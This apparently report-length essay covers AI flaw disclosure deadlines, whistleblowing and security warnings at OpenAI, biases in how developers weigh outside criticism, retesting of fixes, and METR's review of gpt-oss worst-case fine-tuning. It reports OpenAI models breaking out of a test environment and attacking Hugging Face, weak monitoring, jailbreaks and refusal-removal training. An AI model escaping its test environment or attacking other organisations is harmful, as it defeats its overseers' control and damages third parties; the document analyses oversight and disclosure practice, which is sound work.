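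A vendor can keep a flaw private by never answering the report, unless there is a deadline after which the flaw is made public whether or not the vendor has responded.

There is decent evidence that disclosing software flaws speeds up fixes. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and another database and found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For a vendor with a 4% chance of fixing a flaw in any week, that would raise the chance to about 10% and cut the average wait from 25 weeks to about 10. Project Zero's own figures are consistent with this. Schoen (2022), in *A walk through Project Zero metrics*, reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years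 earlier.

The Project Zero figures have no comparison group, so vendors may have started fixing flaws faster for other reasons. Arora and colleagues measured the effect of publication, and the threat of publication may have a weaker effect. Publishing before a fix is ready also exposes users to attackers who read the report, and those users never agreed to the deadline.

A deadline is of limited use if researchers can't look for flaws safely. Many companies now offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the testing rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of the others. They found commitments on response times in 65% and 31%, respectively. AI researchers especially need a safe harbour because trying to make a model misbehave often breaks its terms of use. Even with this protection, some material is legally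 risky to handle. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report that a model produced them, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give guidance on this.

### Where AI flaws fit the model badly

A software patch usually fixes a specific vulnerability, but developers often correct a model by training it further. This makes the bad behaviour rarer without removing it, and a slightly reworded prompt may bring it back. The developer and the person who reported the problem can then disagree about whether the developer has fixed anything by day 90.

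A flaw may also affect several developers' models. If the first developer to fix its model lets the researcher publish, users of the other models are exposed. CERT/CC has long coordinated the disclosure of flaws that affect many software vendors, but Longpre and colleagues found that people who report AI flaws rarely use it. Models that anyone can download pose a harder problem, because the developer can release a corrected version but can't recall the copies people already have.

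Sometimes the evidence is ambiguous. *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report that ChatGPT had leaked private information from other users. A chatbot can invent convincing personal details, so such a report could show either a serious breach or a hallucination, and only the developer can check its internal records. By Uzonyi's account, OpenAI reopened the report, validated it and paid $2,000, but had not approved publication of the case study. A researcher who accepts a company's bounty terms may have less freedom to publish than one who sets a deadline for disclosure.

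These difficulties mostly affect the deadline for a fix. A developer can't promise to eliminate jailbreaks in 90 days, but it can promise to decide within 90 days whether it accepts a finding and to explain what it will change. It could make its own employees the same promise, including when they complain about problems that have no patch, such as weak monitoring.

### The warnings at OpenAI

On September 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had received a warning months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. According to the opening of the story, which Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives about how OpenAI was monitoring its newest models during tests. They worried that the monitoring was inadequate both for judging how advanced the models were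 and for keeping them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no safeguards.

Reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence for the exchange. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly. The headline is slightly unfair, since the executives did reply, but they wrote about the urgency of the release, which did not help anyone check whether the monitoring was adequate. They could have written that the monitors would detect within an hour that a model had left its test environment, and that staff had tested this the week before. The employees could have checked that. If the account is right, the executives dismissed the warning, though nobody has published evidence that better monitoring would have prevented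 the attack.

A fuller Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), describes months of similar concerns. Employees also asked whether the software OpenAI used for everyday security had flaws. Two of them said the company ignored such questions or acted too slowly. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

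The Times also spoke to outside researchers who had found ways to see employees' internal messages, the company's code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. They said OpenAI disregarded them at first. One group worked for Hacktron, a security company that had used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI's systems in July. OpenAI initially questioned their methods. Stuckey wrote scornfully in a shared Slack channel about the lengths they had gone to, but later apologised.

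Hacktron's own timeline is more favorable to OpenAI. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) write that they filed their report on the morning of July 25 and that OpenAI confirmed a fix that night, about 14 hours later, a response they praise for its speed. OpenAI paid them $6,500 on September 1 and noted that its bounty rules excluded testing of the externally hosted forum where they had begun. That exclusion makes Stuckey's irritation easier to understand, as does the researchers' later entry into employees' accounts. But whatever its security chief thought of them, OpenAI plainly acted on their finding.

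In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported through OpenAI's official bounty programme that an attacker who had broken into someone's device could read all of that person's private ChatGPT conversations. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who responded promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw, acknowledged it in its release notes without giving details, and paid $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious flaw.

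The Hacktron researchers had also contacted friends at OpenAI on the day they filed, so it is hard to know how quickly the official channel alone would have led to action in July. That channel, which researchers without friends at OpenAI have to rely on, apparently led to no action in September.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Times that the company takes all safety reports seriously, has internal channels for them, and acts immediately on flaws that independent researchers find. He added that OpenAI was improving its practices, recognised that it needed to move faster, and had slowed some of its development. "Immediately" fairly describes the Hacktron fix but not Wardle's experience. None of the remarks that 凤凰网 relays addresses the two employees' emails. The day before the story appeared, however, OpenAI had announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model,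 because researchers had raised safety concerns.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company who said employees had complained about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Employees complained to top leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

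In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel. The charges have not been proven. Several former employees said they were not surprised. The document search fits their warnings about broad access better than the recording device does.

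OpenAI answered part of this complaint with claims an auditor could check. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store does not contain the numerical values that make up its models. In August it also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. If so, the company eventually acted on some of its staff's complaints, though nearly four years after the earliest ones.

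Both news stories rely heavily on people who were unhappy with OpenAI's response, so they probably leave out warnings that managers quietly acted on.

### Staff channels and the freedom to use them

An employee who reports a problem depends on the recipient for a salary. Until May 2024, OpenAI also had financial leverage over people who had left. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company released former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo, who now runs a research nonprofit, was free to tell the Times that OpenAI's security measures seemed very bad and that its competitors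 were not much better.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assessed whistleblowing at nine developers by how openly each company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Seven outside experts considered these measures along with each company's legal structure and gave one grade for governance and accountability, so whistleblowing has no separate grade. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

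The experts found the text of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for suppressing dissent in other ways, which shows why they looked beyond the text. The index recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek set up a whistleblowing policy and publicise it. The institute campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, and several of its reviewers are well-known critics of the industry, so the grading is strict. But publishing a policy takes little effort, and strict grading doesn't explain a company's failure to do it.

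The index used evidence from before June 3, 2026, so it missed the most serious recent dispute about speaking up. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, and he said OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal. The letter says the rules for that investigation were still being written while it was under way. Wang's dismissal concerned access to an executive's mailbox, which the letter attributes to a failure by the IT department.

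OpenAI replied that the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Companies have to protect secrets, and an employer can't easily discuss individual cases in public.

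But the two sides also disagree about whether the rules on talking to outside assessors were clear at the time, which doesn't depend on anyone's personnel file. OpenAI could publish those rules as they stood that summer. Until it does, employees who work with outsiders have to guess which conversations could get them fired, and cautious people will have fewer of them. Whistleblower laws don't remove this uncertainty, because most of these conversations are ordinary work that nobody involved considers whistleblowing. People also keep quiet in professions with far older rules. Some doctors, for example, fail to report incompetent colleagues. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would do the company little harm even if it was right about all three dismissals.

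## Weighing criticism of one's own system

Someone with the power to act on a warning may be honest, capable and worried about safety, and still undervalue criticism of a system they helped to build. Psychologists have found several reasons for this. Most of their participants were students or paid volunteers, but some were auditors, NASA staff or practising scientists.

### Criticism from outsiders

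People take the same criticism worse from an outsider than from a member of their own group. Matthew Hornsey, a social psychologist, and colleagues gave Australians a script in which a speaker made negative or positive comments about Australia. Some participants read that the speaker was Australian, and others read that the speaker was foreign. Participants tolerated the Australian critic surprisingly well and reacted more defensively to the foreign one. Psychologists call this difference the intergroup sensitivity effect.

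Later experiments varied the critic's experience of Australia to test whether participants had simply assumed that foreigners knew less about the country. Experience didn't help foreign critics, although a lack of it could hurt Australian ones. Participants responded to whether they believed the critic meant to be constructive. Outside testers may therefore get a fairer hearing by showing that they want to help than by listing their credentials.

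*Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* reports that many early experiments had too few participants and relied on questionnaires. Its larger, preregistered experiment found the effect again in both questionnaires and behaviour. The effect was even larger among bystanders who did not belong to the criticised group. This suggests that people are enforcing a social rule against criticising other people's groups, as well as defending their own. If so, a manager from another department might also be too hard on an outside critic.

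Some evidence suggests that the intergroup sensitivity effect also occurs in business. *Intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions* (Liang, 2021) reports a significant effect in an online experiment in which 452 people read about a company merger. OpenAI's security chief may have shown the same effect when he at first scorned the Hacktron researchers, though he had other reasons to be annoyed.

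### Advice and power

People also give too little weight to advice that isn't meant as criticism. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. A tester who raises one false alarm may therefore need several good reports to regain trust.

Researchers measure the discount by how far people move towards the advice:

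weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw another student's estimate for each event and could revise their own, with a small bonus for accuracy. Yaniv measured how much weight they gave the advice, where 0 means ignoring it, 1 means adopting it, and 0.5 means averaging the two estimates. The average weight was only 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students had an average weight below 0.5. Suppose a student had guessed that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and saw an estimate of 1830. A weight of 0.27 would have moved the student to about 1885, whereas averaging the two estimates would have given 1867 or 1868, very close to the true date of 1869.

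The advisers were students much like the participants, so most participants had no good reason to trust themselves so much more than the advisers. Yaniv suggests that they discounted the advice because they knew the reasons for their own estimates but not for anyone else's. Students who knew more discounted advice more, and students gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate. Both tendencies could lead developers to discount important safety findings, because their engineers know a great deal about the model and the most important findings are those furthest from what the engineers believe.

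Power seems to make people discount advice more. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011), 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. They then wrote about a time they had power over others, a time they lacked it, or, in the control group, their recent meals. Everyone then saw estimates that supposedly came from another participant but were actually the correct values, rounded to the nearest dollar. People who had written about having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for the control group. They were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate.

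In another experiment, See and colleagues had 126 students estimate tuition fees at seven universities, with advice of varying quality from real students. The powerful group gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the powerless group. The powerful group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, and the powerless group's by $8,748. That difference in error could be due to chance (p = 0.086), so the experiment is only weak evidence that power made people less accurate, though the paper's summary states it without qualification.

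Writing a few sentences about power only weakly resembles running a company, so See and colleagues also surveyed 208 professionals. The professionals rated their own power at work, and about four coworkers of each rated how open that person was to advice. People who reported more power were rated as less open, but the link was weak and appeared only after the researchers allowed for gender, how long the coworkers had known the person, and how good a leader they thought the person was. Coworkers also tended to see people who took advice as better leaders, so an executive who worries that listening to a tester will look weak may be mistaken.

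### Stricter scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

People who read a test report also judge the quality of the test, and their judgement tends to depend on the result. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes Jonathan Koehler's research on this tendency in scientists. In his first experiment, Koehler gave participants weak or strong beliefs about two invented issues and then showed them research of high or low quality. They rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs more favourably, especially if the beliefs were strong.

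Koehler then tested people with real convictions about telepathy. He sent 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics an invented telepathy experiment, varying its quality and result. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, a little over 110 people in total. Both groups gave higher ratings to studies whose results they agreed with. The sceptics did so somewhat more, though the evidence for that difference was weak.

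The sceptics were almost certainly right about telepathy, but they still judged the same methods differently depending on the result. A developer's engineers can likewise be right that their model is safe and still judge a test's methods by whether they agree with its result. Scientific training doesn't seem to prevent this. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations of Hypothetical Research Findings*, found that prior beliefs influenced psychologists in particular.

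Strict scrutiny can be useful, but it becomes a problem when reviewers are less strict about results they like. In a 1977 experiment that MacCoun describes, Michael Mahoney sent experts versions of a manuscript with the same methods but different results. Every version contained a technical mistake that Mahoney had made by accident, and experts who disliked the results were more likely to notice it.

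Suppose a developer runs 100 safety tests, of which ten contain errors that exaggerate the danger and ten contain errors that hide it. If the staff recheck only the alarming results, they will correct the ten exaggerations and leave the ten false reassurances in place. The overall results will then be too optimistic, even though every correction was valid.

### Auditors with a stake and managers who don't listen

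An auditor who works for a company may come to see its accounts more favourably without noticing. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest American firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor (p = 0.037). When asked for the right figures, those assigned to the company also gave somewhat more favourable ones, but this difference could have been due to chance.

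The effect was modest, at eight percentage points, but the pressure on the auditors was also slight, because they had no real client and no fee at risk. They also had good reason to be on their guard, since they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

Moore and colleagues tested whether people with a stake believe their own biased judgements. They recruited 112 members of the public for an experiment in which agents advised the buyer or the seller of an invented company. Each agent also valued the company privately and earned extra money if the valuation was close to the experts' figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When asked how far their role had shifted their valuations, sellers'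 agents said $0.89 million on average and buyers' agents said $0.13 million, which together account for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

Whether the agents received a fixed fee or a share of their client's gains made no significant difference. In a further experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and the two sides still disagreed. Of these agents, 57% bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were right. A developer's safety team could be similarly biased even if no bonus depended on the release. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), uses the term "moral seduction" for how professionals become compromised without realising it.

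Managers sometimes continue a project despite an auditor's warning, which Mark Keil and other researchers on troubled software projects call the deaf effect. In their experiments, participants play a manager who must decide whether to continue a project after an internal auditor warns about it. Their work suggests that managers give a warning more weight when they see the auditor as a partner than when they see an opponent. Prior commitment probably also matters. MacCoun suggests that wishful thinking may affect people most when they have to reconsider a position they have taken in public. An AI developer may be in this position if it has already announced a release date when a late test result arrives.

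### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event in which luck helped to prevent a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The ratings were about as high after a near miss as after a success, but differed after a failure.

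In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave only some participants information about past near misses. Those participants chose riskier options, apparently because they felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This is a problem for anyone who relies on written risk assessments, because a team could start taking more risks without changing the probability in its report.

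People also interpret a near miss according to what they already think of the technology. In experiments by Scott Plous that MacCoun summarises, participants read about a nuclear breakdown that had not become a catastrophe. Supporters of the technology felt safer afterwards, and opponents felt less safe. Both reactions were partly justified, since something had failed but something else had prevented a catastrophe.

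When a model gets past a restriction during a test and does no damage, the important question for an AI developer is what prevented the damage. If an automatic monitor stopped the model within a minute, the developer has learned that the monitor can work, but if an engineer happened to look at the right screen, the developer has learned only that it was lucky. When the same fault repeatedly causes no harm, an organisation may stop seeing it as a fault, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

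### When discounting is reasonable

Developers may be right to give outside criticism of their systems less weight. Outsiders often know less about the system, they can misread what they see, and some of them benefit from attention. *Decision-making for a social world* offers an evolutionary version of this argument, that it makes sense to favour our own beliefs to some extent because our minds work for our own good, while other people may try to mislead us.

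Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to test this defence. The calculation starts with the prior, which is the probability before the evidence arrives. It then multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose insiders think there is a 10% chance that their model has a serious fault. An outside tester flags 70% of models that have such a fault and 20% of models that don't, so a flag is 3.5 times as likely if the model is faulty. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be faulty. The tester would flag 70 of those, along with 180 of the 900 sound models. So 70 of the 250 flagged models, or 28%, would be faulty.

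This supports the insiders up to a point, since a single flag from this fairly good tester is more likely to be a false alarm than not. But 28% is nearly three times the starting figure. If a second tester with the same record independently flags the model, the probability rises to about 58%. Now suppose that an insider treats each flag as only 1.5 times likelier under a fault:

| | Before testing | One flag | Two flags | Three flags |
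|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading (ratio 3.5) | 10% | 28% | 58% | 83% |
| Discounting insider (ratio 1.5) | 10% | 14% | 20% | 27% |

The gap matters most when someone has to decide. Under MacCoun's rule, a person should act once the probability of a fault exceeds the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a missed fault. If releasing a faulty model is three times as bad as delaying a sound one, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. At that threshold, someone who reads the evidence correctly would delay the model after one flag, while an insider who discounts the evidence would delay it only after three.

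The insider could reply that people may reasonably start from different priors and set different thresholds. MacCoun accepts both as possible grounds for disagreement, although philosophers still argue about personal priors. But neither a different prior nor a different threshold justifies misjudging the strength of the evidence. If the tester's record is 70% and 20%, the ratio is 3.5, and using 1.5 understates the evidence.

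Insiders, however, rarely know the tester's record. Suppose an insider thinks the tester is equally likely to be the competent one above or a useless one who flags half of all models, whether or not they are faulty. One flag then raises the probability of a fault to only 16%, close to the discounting insider's 14%. It also raises the probability that the tester is useless from 50% to 67%, because the model is probably sound and a useless tester flags sound models more often. Insiders can therefore think less of a tester after an unwelcome report without being defensive.

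A developer can usually investigate a critical report itself. If the report contains the exact prompts and model version, an engineer can repeat the test, and the tester's reputation then hardly matters. A developer that often works with the same testers can measure how often they raise false alarms by giving them some models with planted faults and some without. Discounting an unknown tester's report is reasonable for a day or two, but it is much harder to defend if months have passed and nobody has tried to reproduce the result.

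The testers' independence also matters. If two testers use the same flawed method, the second flag adds little and the correct answer stays near 28%, so insiders are right to ask about it. But people tend to make the opposite error, giving additional opinions too little weight. According to Yaniv (2012), people give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they hear two, four or eight. On that pattern, a developer could collect reports from eight independent testers and change its view little more than it would have after two.

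### From the laboratory to the company

None of these experiments involved an AI developer's staff judging a finding about their own model. The numbers depend on tasks with coins in jars and invented accounts, so they don't show that executives give outside testers a weight of 0.19, or that a safety team approves eight percentage points too many releases. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to AI developers, because the studies closest to working life, with practising auditors, NASA staff and real coworkers, had results in the same direction as those with students.

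The biases could be larger inside a company than in an experiment because employees, unlike participants, have spent months or years on a model, may own shares in the company, and will keep working with the same colleagues. They could also be smaller because employees have more time and can consult each other or ask for another test, which most participants could not do.

MacCoun concludes that the biases are often subtle and small, and that strong evidence leaves less room for them. He also cites research showing that jurors' personal feelings affect verdicts more when the trial evidence is ambiguous. Bias should therefore do less harm when a researcher can show a developer a flaw that can be reproduced every time than when a finding rests on judgement. Findings that rest on judgement include warnings that monitoring is inadequate and measurements that depend on how the tester counts cheating,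 such as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Correctives

Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to help much. In 1985 Charles Lord and colleagues tried two instructions on people evaluating research about a subject on which they had strong views. MacCoun reports that asking them to be unbiased did not remove the bias, but asking them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had produced the opposite result did. A developer could similarly ask anyone who criticises a test whether they would have objected to the method if the model had passed. This takes almost no effort, although the experiment doesn't show that the effect would survive months of pressure to release a model.

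A developer can apply the same idea to a whole organisation by fixing its criteria before seeing the results. Lord and colleagues showed why this is needed in an earlier experiment with 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty. Participants learned each study's result before its method. One supporter praised the careful choice of states in a study that favoured the death penalty, while another found too many flaws in the choice of states when a study with the same design reached the opposite result. If they had written down beforehand what counted as a good choice of states, they would have found it harder to change their standards.

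This is a sound argument for safety frameworks with thresholds, but the evidence for it is indirect, because Lord and colleagues tested instructions to individuals, not rules for companies. A company can also rewrite fixed criteria after an awkward result, and the criteria can't cover what nobody foresaw, such as the expert testers' unease about the GPT-4o update. Developers therefore need a way to consider findings that match none of their criteria.

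A developer can also hide the source of a report from the people who assess it. If people are harsher on outsiders' criticism, they should judge it more fairly when they don't know where it came from. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 published articles, gave them invented authors and institutions, and sent them back to the scientific journals that had printed them. Editors recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine, which suggests that names might matter a lot. But MacCoun cites very low agreement rates among reviewers, so the journals might have rejected some of these articles on resubmission even under their original names.

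Inside an AI company, engineers may recognise a report's author from its style or test methods. Hiding the source also hides the tester's record, which the Bayesian example depends on. To keep that information, a developer could have assessors judge the methods and evidence without names, write down their view, and then adjust it after learning who the tester was and how often that tester had been right.

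Having a separate group respond to each finding in writing addresses the problem of developers having a stake in the outcome, but how well this works depends on whom the group reports to. The auditors in the accounting experiment shifted their judgements after just reading who had hired them. Other research has found that people's views move towards those of anyone they must justify themselves to, if they know what that person wants. A review group appointed by the company's leadership, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, may therefore shift its judgements towards what the leadership wants.

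A written answer is useful because the tester can check it and point out where it is wrong. Writing one doesn't by itself make people more moderate. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found that people who wrote or talked about a subject became more extreme as often as those who read mixed evidence about it. People who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, so a clever team can write a persuasive defence of a bad decision.

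Groups can reduce bias, but MacCoun and colleagues found that collective decisions often amplify a bias that most members share. If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But experiments on group decisions show that groups usually don't accept a correct answer until it has some support. If two of the five have to notice the fault before the group accepts it, the chance falls to 47%.

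Some organisations try to solve this by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority whatever they personally believe. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter thought more widely and produced better ideas than groups with an assigned advocate, who tended to prompt people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. An assigned critic may still be better than none, especially on technical matters where the group can check the argument, but everyone knows that this critic will stop objecting when the exercise ends, while a sincere dissenter might continue.

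A developer can invite the person who reported a safety finding to the meeting that decides what to do about it, along with someone who has reproduced the result and reached the same conclusion. This brings sincere disagreement into the meeting, which the developer can't get by ordering someone to disagree.

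## Answering recommendations and checking the fix

A tester's report usually ends with recommendations, and a developer can welcome the report but still lose track of some of them. This is less likely if the developer answers each recommendation separately, giving a reason for each one it refuses and naming a date and a responsible person for each one it accepts. After the change, someone repeats the test that produced the finding, and the person who made the finding judges whether the matter is closed.

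Answering each recommendation separately matters because some are harder to adopt than others. A developer that answers a report as a whole can truthfully write that it adopted most of the recommendations, even if it skipped the one that would have delayed the release.

A tester who decides whether a finding has been fixed need not have the power to stop the developer from going ahead. The decision only determines whether the record describes the finding as fixed, partly fixed or disputed, and the developer can add its own view. Developers may object that a tester could keep raising the standard, but these limits reduce the harm that would do. A developer that closes its own findings is tempted to lower the standard, because every closure makes it look better.

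### Retesting

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose an attack used to work half the time and a fix has cut this to 5%. A tester who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing every attempt fail, and might wrongly conclude that the attack no longer works. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%, the tester needs 59 failures in a row. A 5% rate is still useful to attackers, because someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

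The developer knows which prompts exposed the problem and can block them without fixing its cause. The tester should therefore add variants the developer has never seen. If the original prompts no longer produce the unsafe behavior but the variants do, the developer has fixed only the tested prompts.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, so before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 it tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model further to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars. OpenAI concluded that the resulting model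 would not reach "High" in its Preparedness Framework, the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

METR reviewed the method of these experiments but was not asked whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved its tests of dangerous capabilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR read a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on an older model, and then met the researchers. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

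The 14-day limit was practical because advice that takes too long to follow can't affect a release. But it also made a high adoption rate easier to reach, because a proposal for a two-month test would have been out of scope and OpenAI would never have had to refuse it. METR noted that the scope also excluded the possibility of a biology start-up heavily retraining the model and publishing the result for others to build on. A developer could keep a second list, with later dates, for such matters.

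| METR's urgent request | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Corrected a version that had overstated performance and reran all the models | Implemented |
| Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures into which another model had inserted errors | Implemented |
| Plot how biology and hacking results change with more computation per task | Provided plots for one evaluation | Implemented |
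| State the assumed skills, computing power and data of attackers with few resources | Defined the attacker it had in mind | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability in the results | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Implemented |
| Give clear, justified criteria for rating a model High | Described a "holistic process" and explained why it used ProtocolQA | Partly addressed |

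The extra training was the most valuable of these changes, because it could have overturned OpenAI's conclusion. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test except ProtocolQA, one of four, so METR reasoned that this test might decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI followed the recommendation and reran the test after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still fell short of the experts at correcting procedures, so OpenAI's conclusion did not change.

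According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on drawing out the model's abilities, two of six on further tests, one of three requests for information, and none for the single proposed safeguard. The difference probably comes from the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists as implemented but METR considered only partly met.

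METR also graded some requests generously. It had asked for plots on both biology and hacking, but marked the request as implemented after finding plots for only one evaluation. By a stricter count, OpenAI had fully met four of the six urgent requests.

OpenAI also published totals for all its outside reviewers: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine urgent ones. That leaves ten non-urgent recommendations, but METR alone reported making 11. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests or graded their urgency differently. Readers could have seen the reason for the mismatch if both sides had used one numbered list.

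### The missing thresholds

METR's unresolved request mattered because the same score can look safe or worrying depending on the baseline. One biology test covered practical knowledge that people usually gain only through experience. Every model OpenAI tested scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, but none scored above the experts' consensus score of 80%. For another test, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI published an indicative threshold, also the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. But METR found no published rule for which baselines a model had to beat before OpenAI would rate it High.

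OpenAI answered that it weighs test results together with threat models, safeguards and other evidence, which is consistent with its Preparedness Framework. There is a case for this approach, because tests can be faulty, as the early version of ProtocolQA was, and a developer that mechanically followed a fixed score could make a foolish decision.

METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had set them before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Such thresholds could stop OpenAI's staff from changing their standards after an unwelcome result, but outsiders cannot check whether these thresholds did. METR suggested a compromise in which a developer updates its thresholds regularly and shows them to the public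 or to outside reviewers before any test that uses them.

OpenAI neither agreed to the request and set a date nor refused it and explained what harm publication would do, so METR had to ask twice and still could not close the item. METR was able to publish this disagreement, although OpenAI had the right to approve the text.

### Three refusals

OpenAI gave METR its reasons for each recommendation it declined. It gave the public reasons for only three of the 11 recommendations it did not act on, all of them urgent. The model card does not identify who made these recommendations.

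One reviewer asked OpenAI to use "best-of-N" in all its evaluations, which means letting a model attempt a task many times and keeping the best result, as a patient attacker would. OpenAI replied that it had done some of these experiments elsewhere and expected little benefit from repeating everything. Wallace and colleagues provide some support for that expectation. They found that letting many copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve its results on a multiple-choice biology test.

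But voting can fail where best-of-N succeeds. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote among many copies will almost always choose the wrong answer, while 12 attempts will include at least one right answer 98.6% of the time (1 − 0.7¹²). An attacker gains from this only by recognising the right answer, which is often hard in biology but easy in hacking, where an attack either works or doesn't. OpenAI's main hacking test already counted a success in any of 12 attempts, so it covered much of the request for hacking. Yet OpenAI warned, in discussing that test, that better supporting software or methods "could substantially increase observed performance", which is hard to reconcile with expecting little from further work. OpenAI's rejection of the request counts as reasoned, because the missing tests would show whether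 it was right, but OpenAI gave little evidence for biology.

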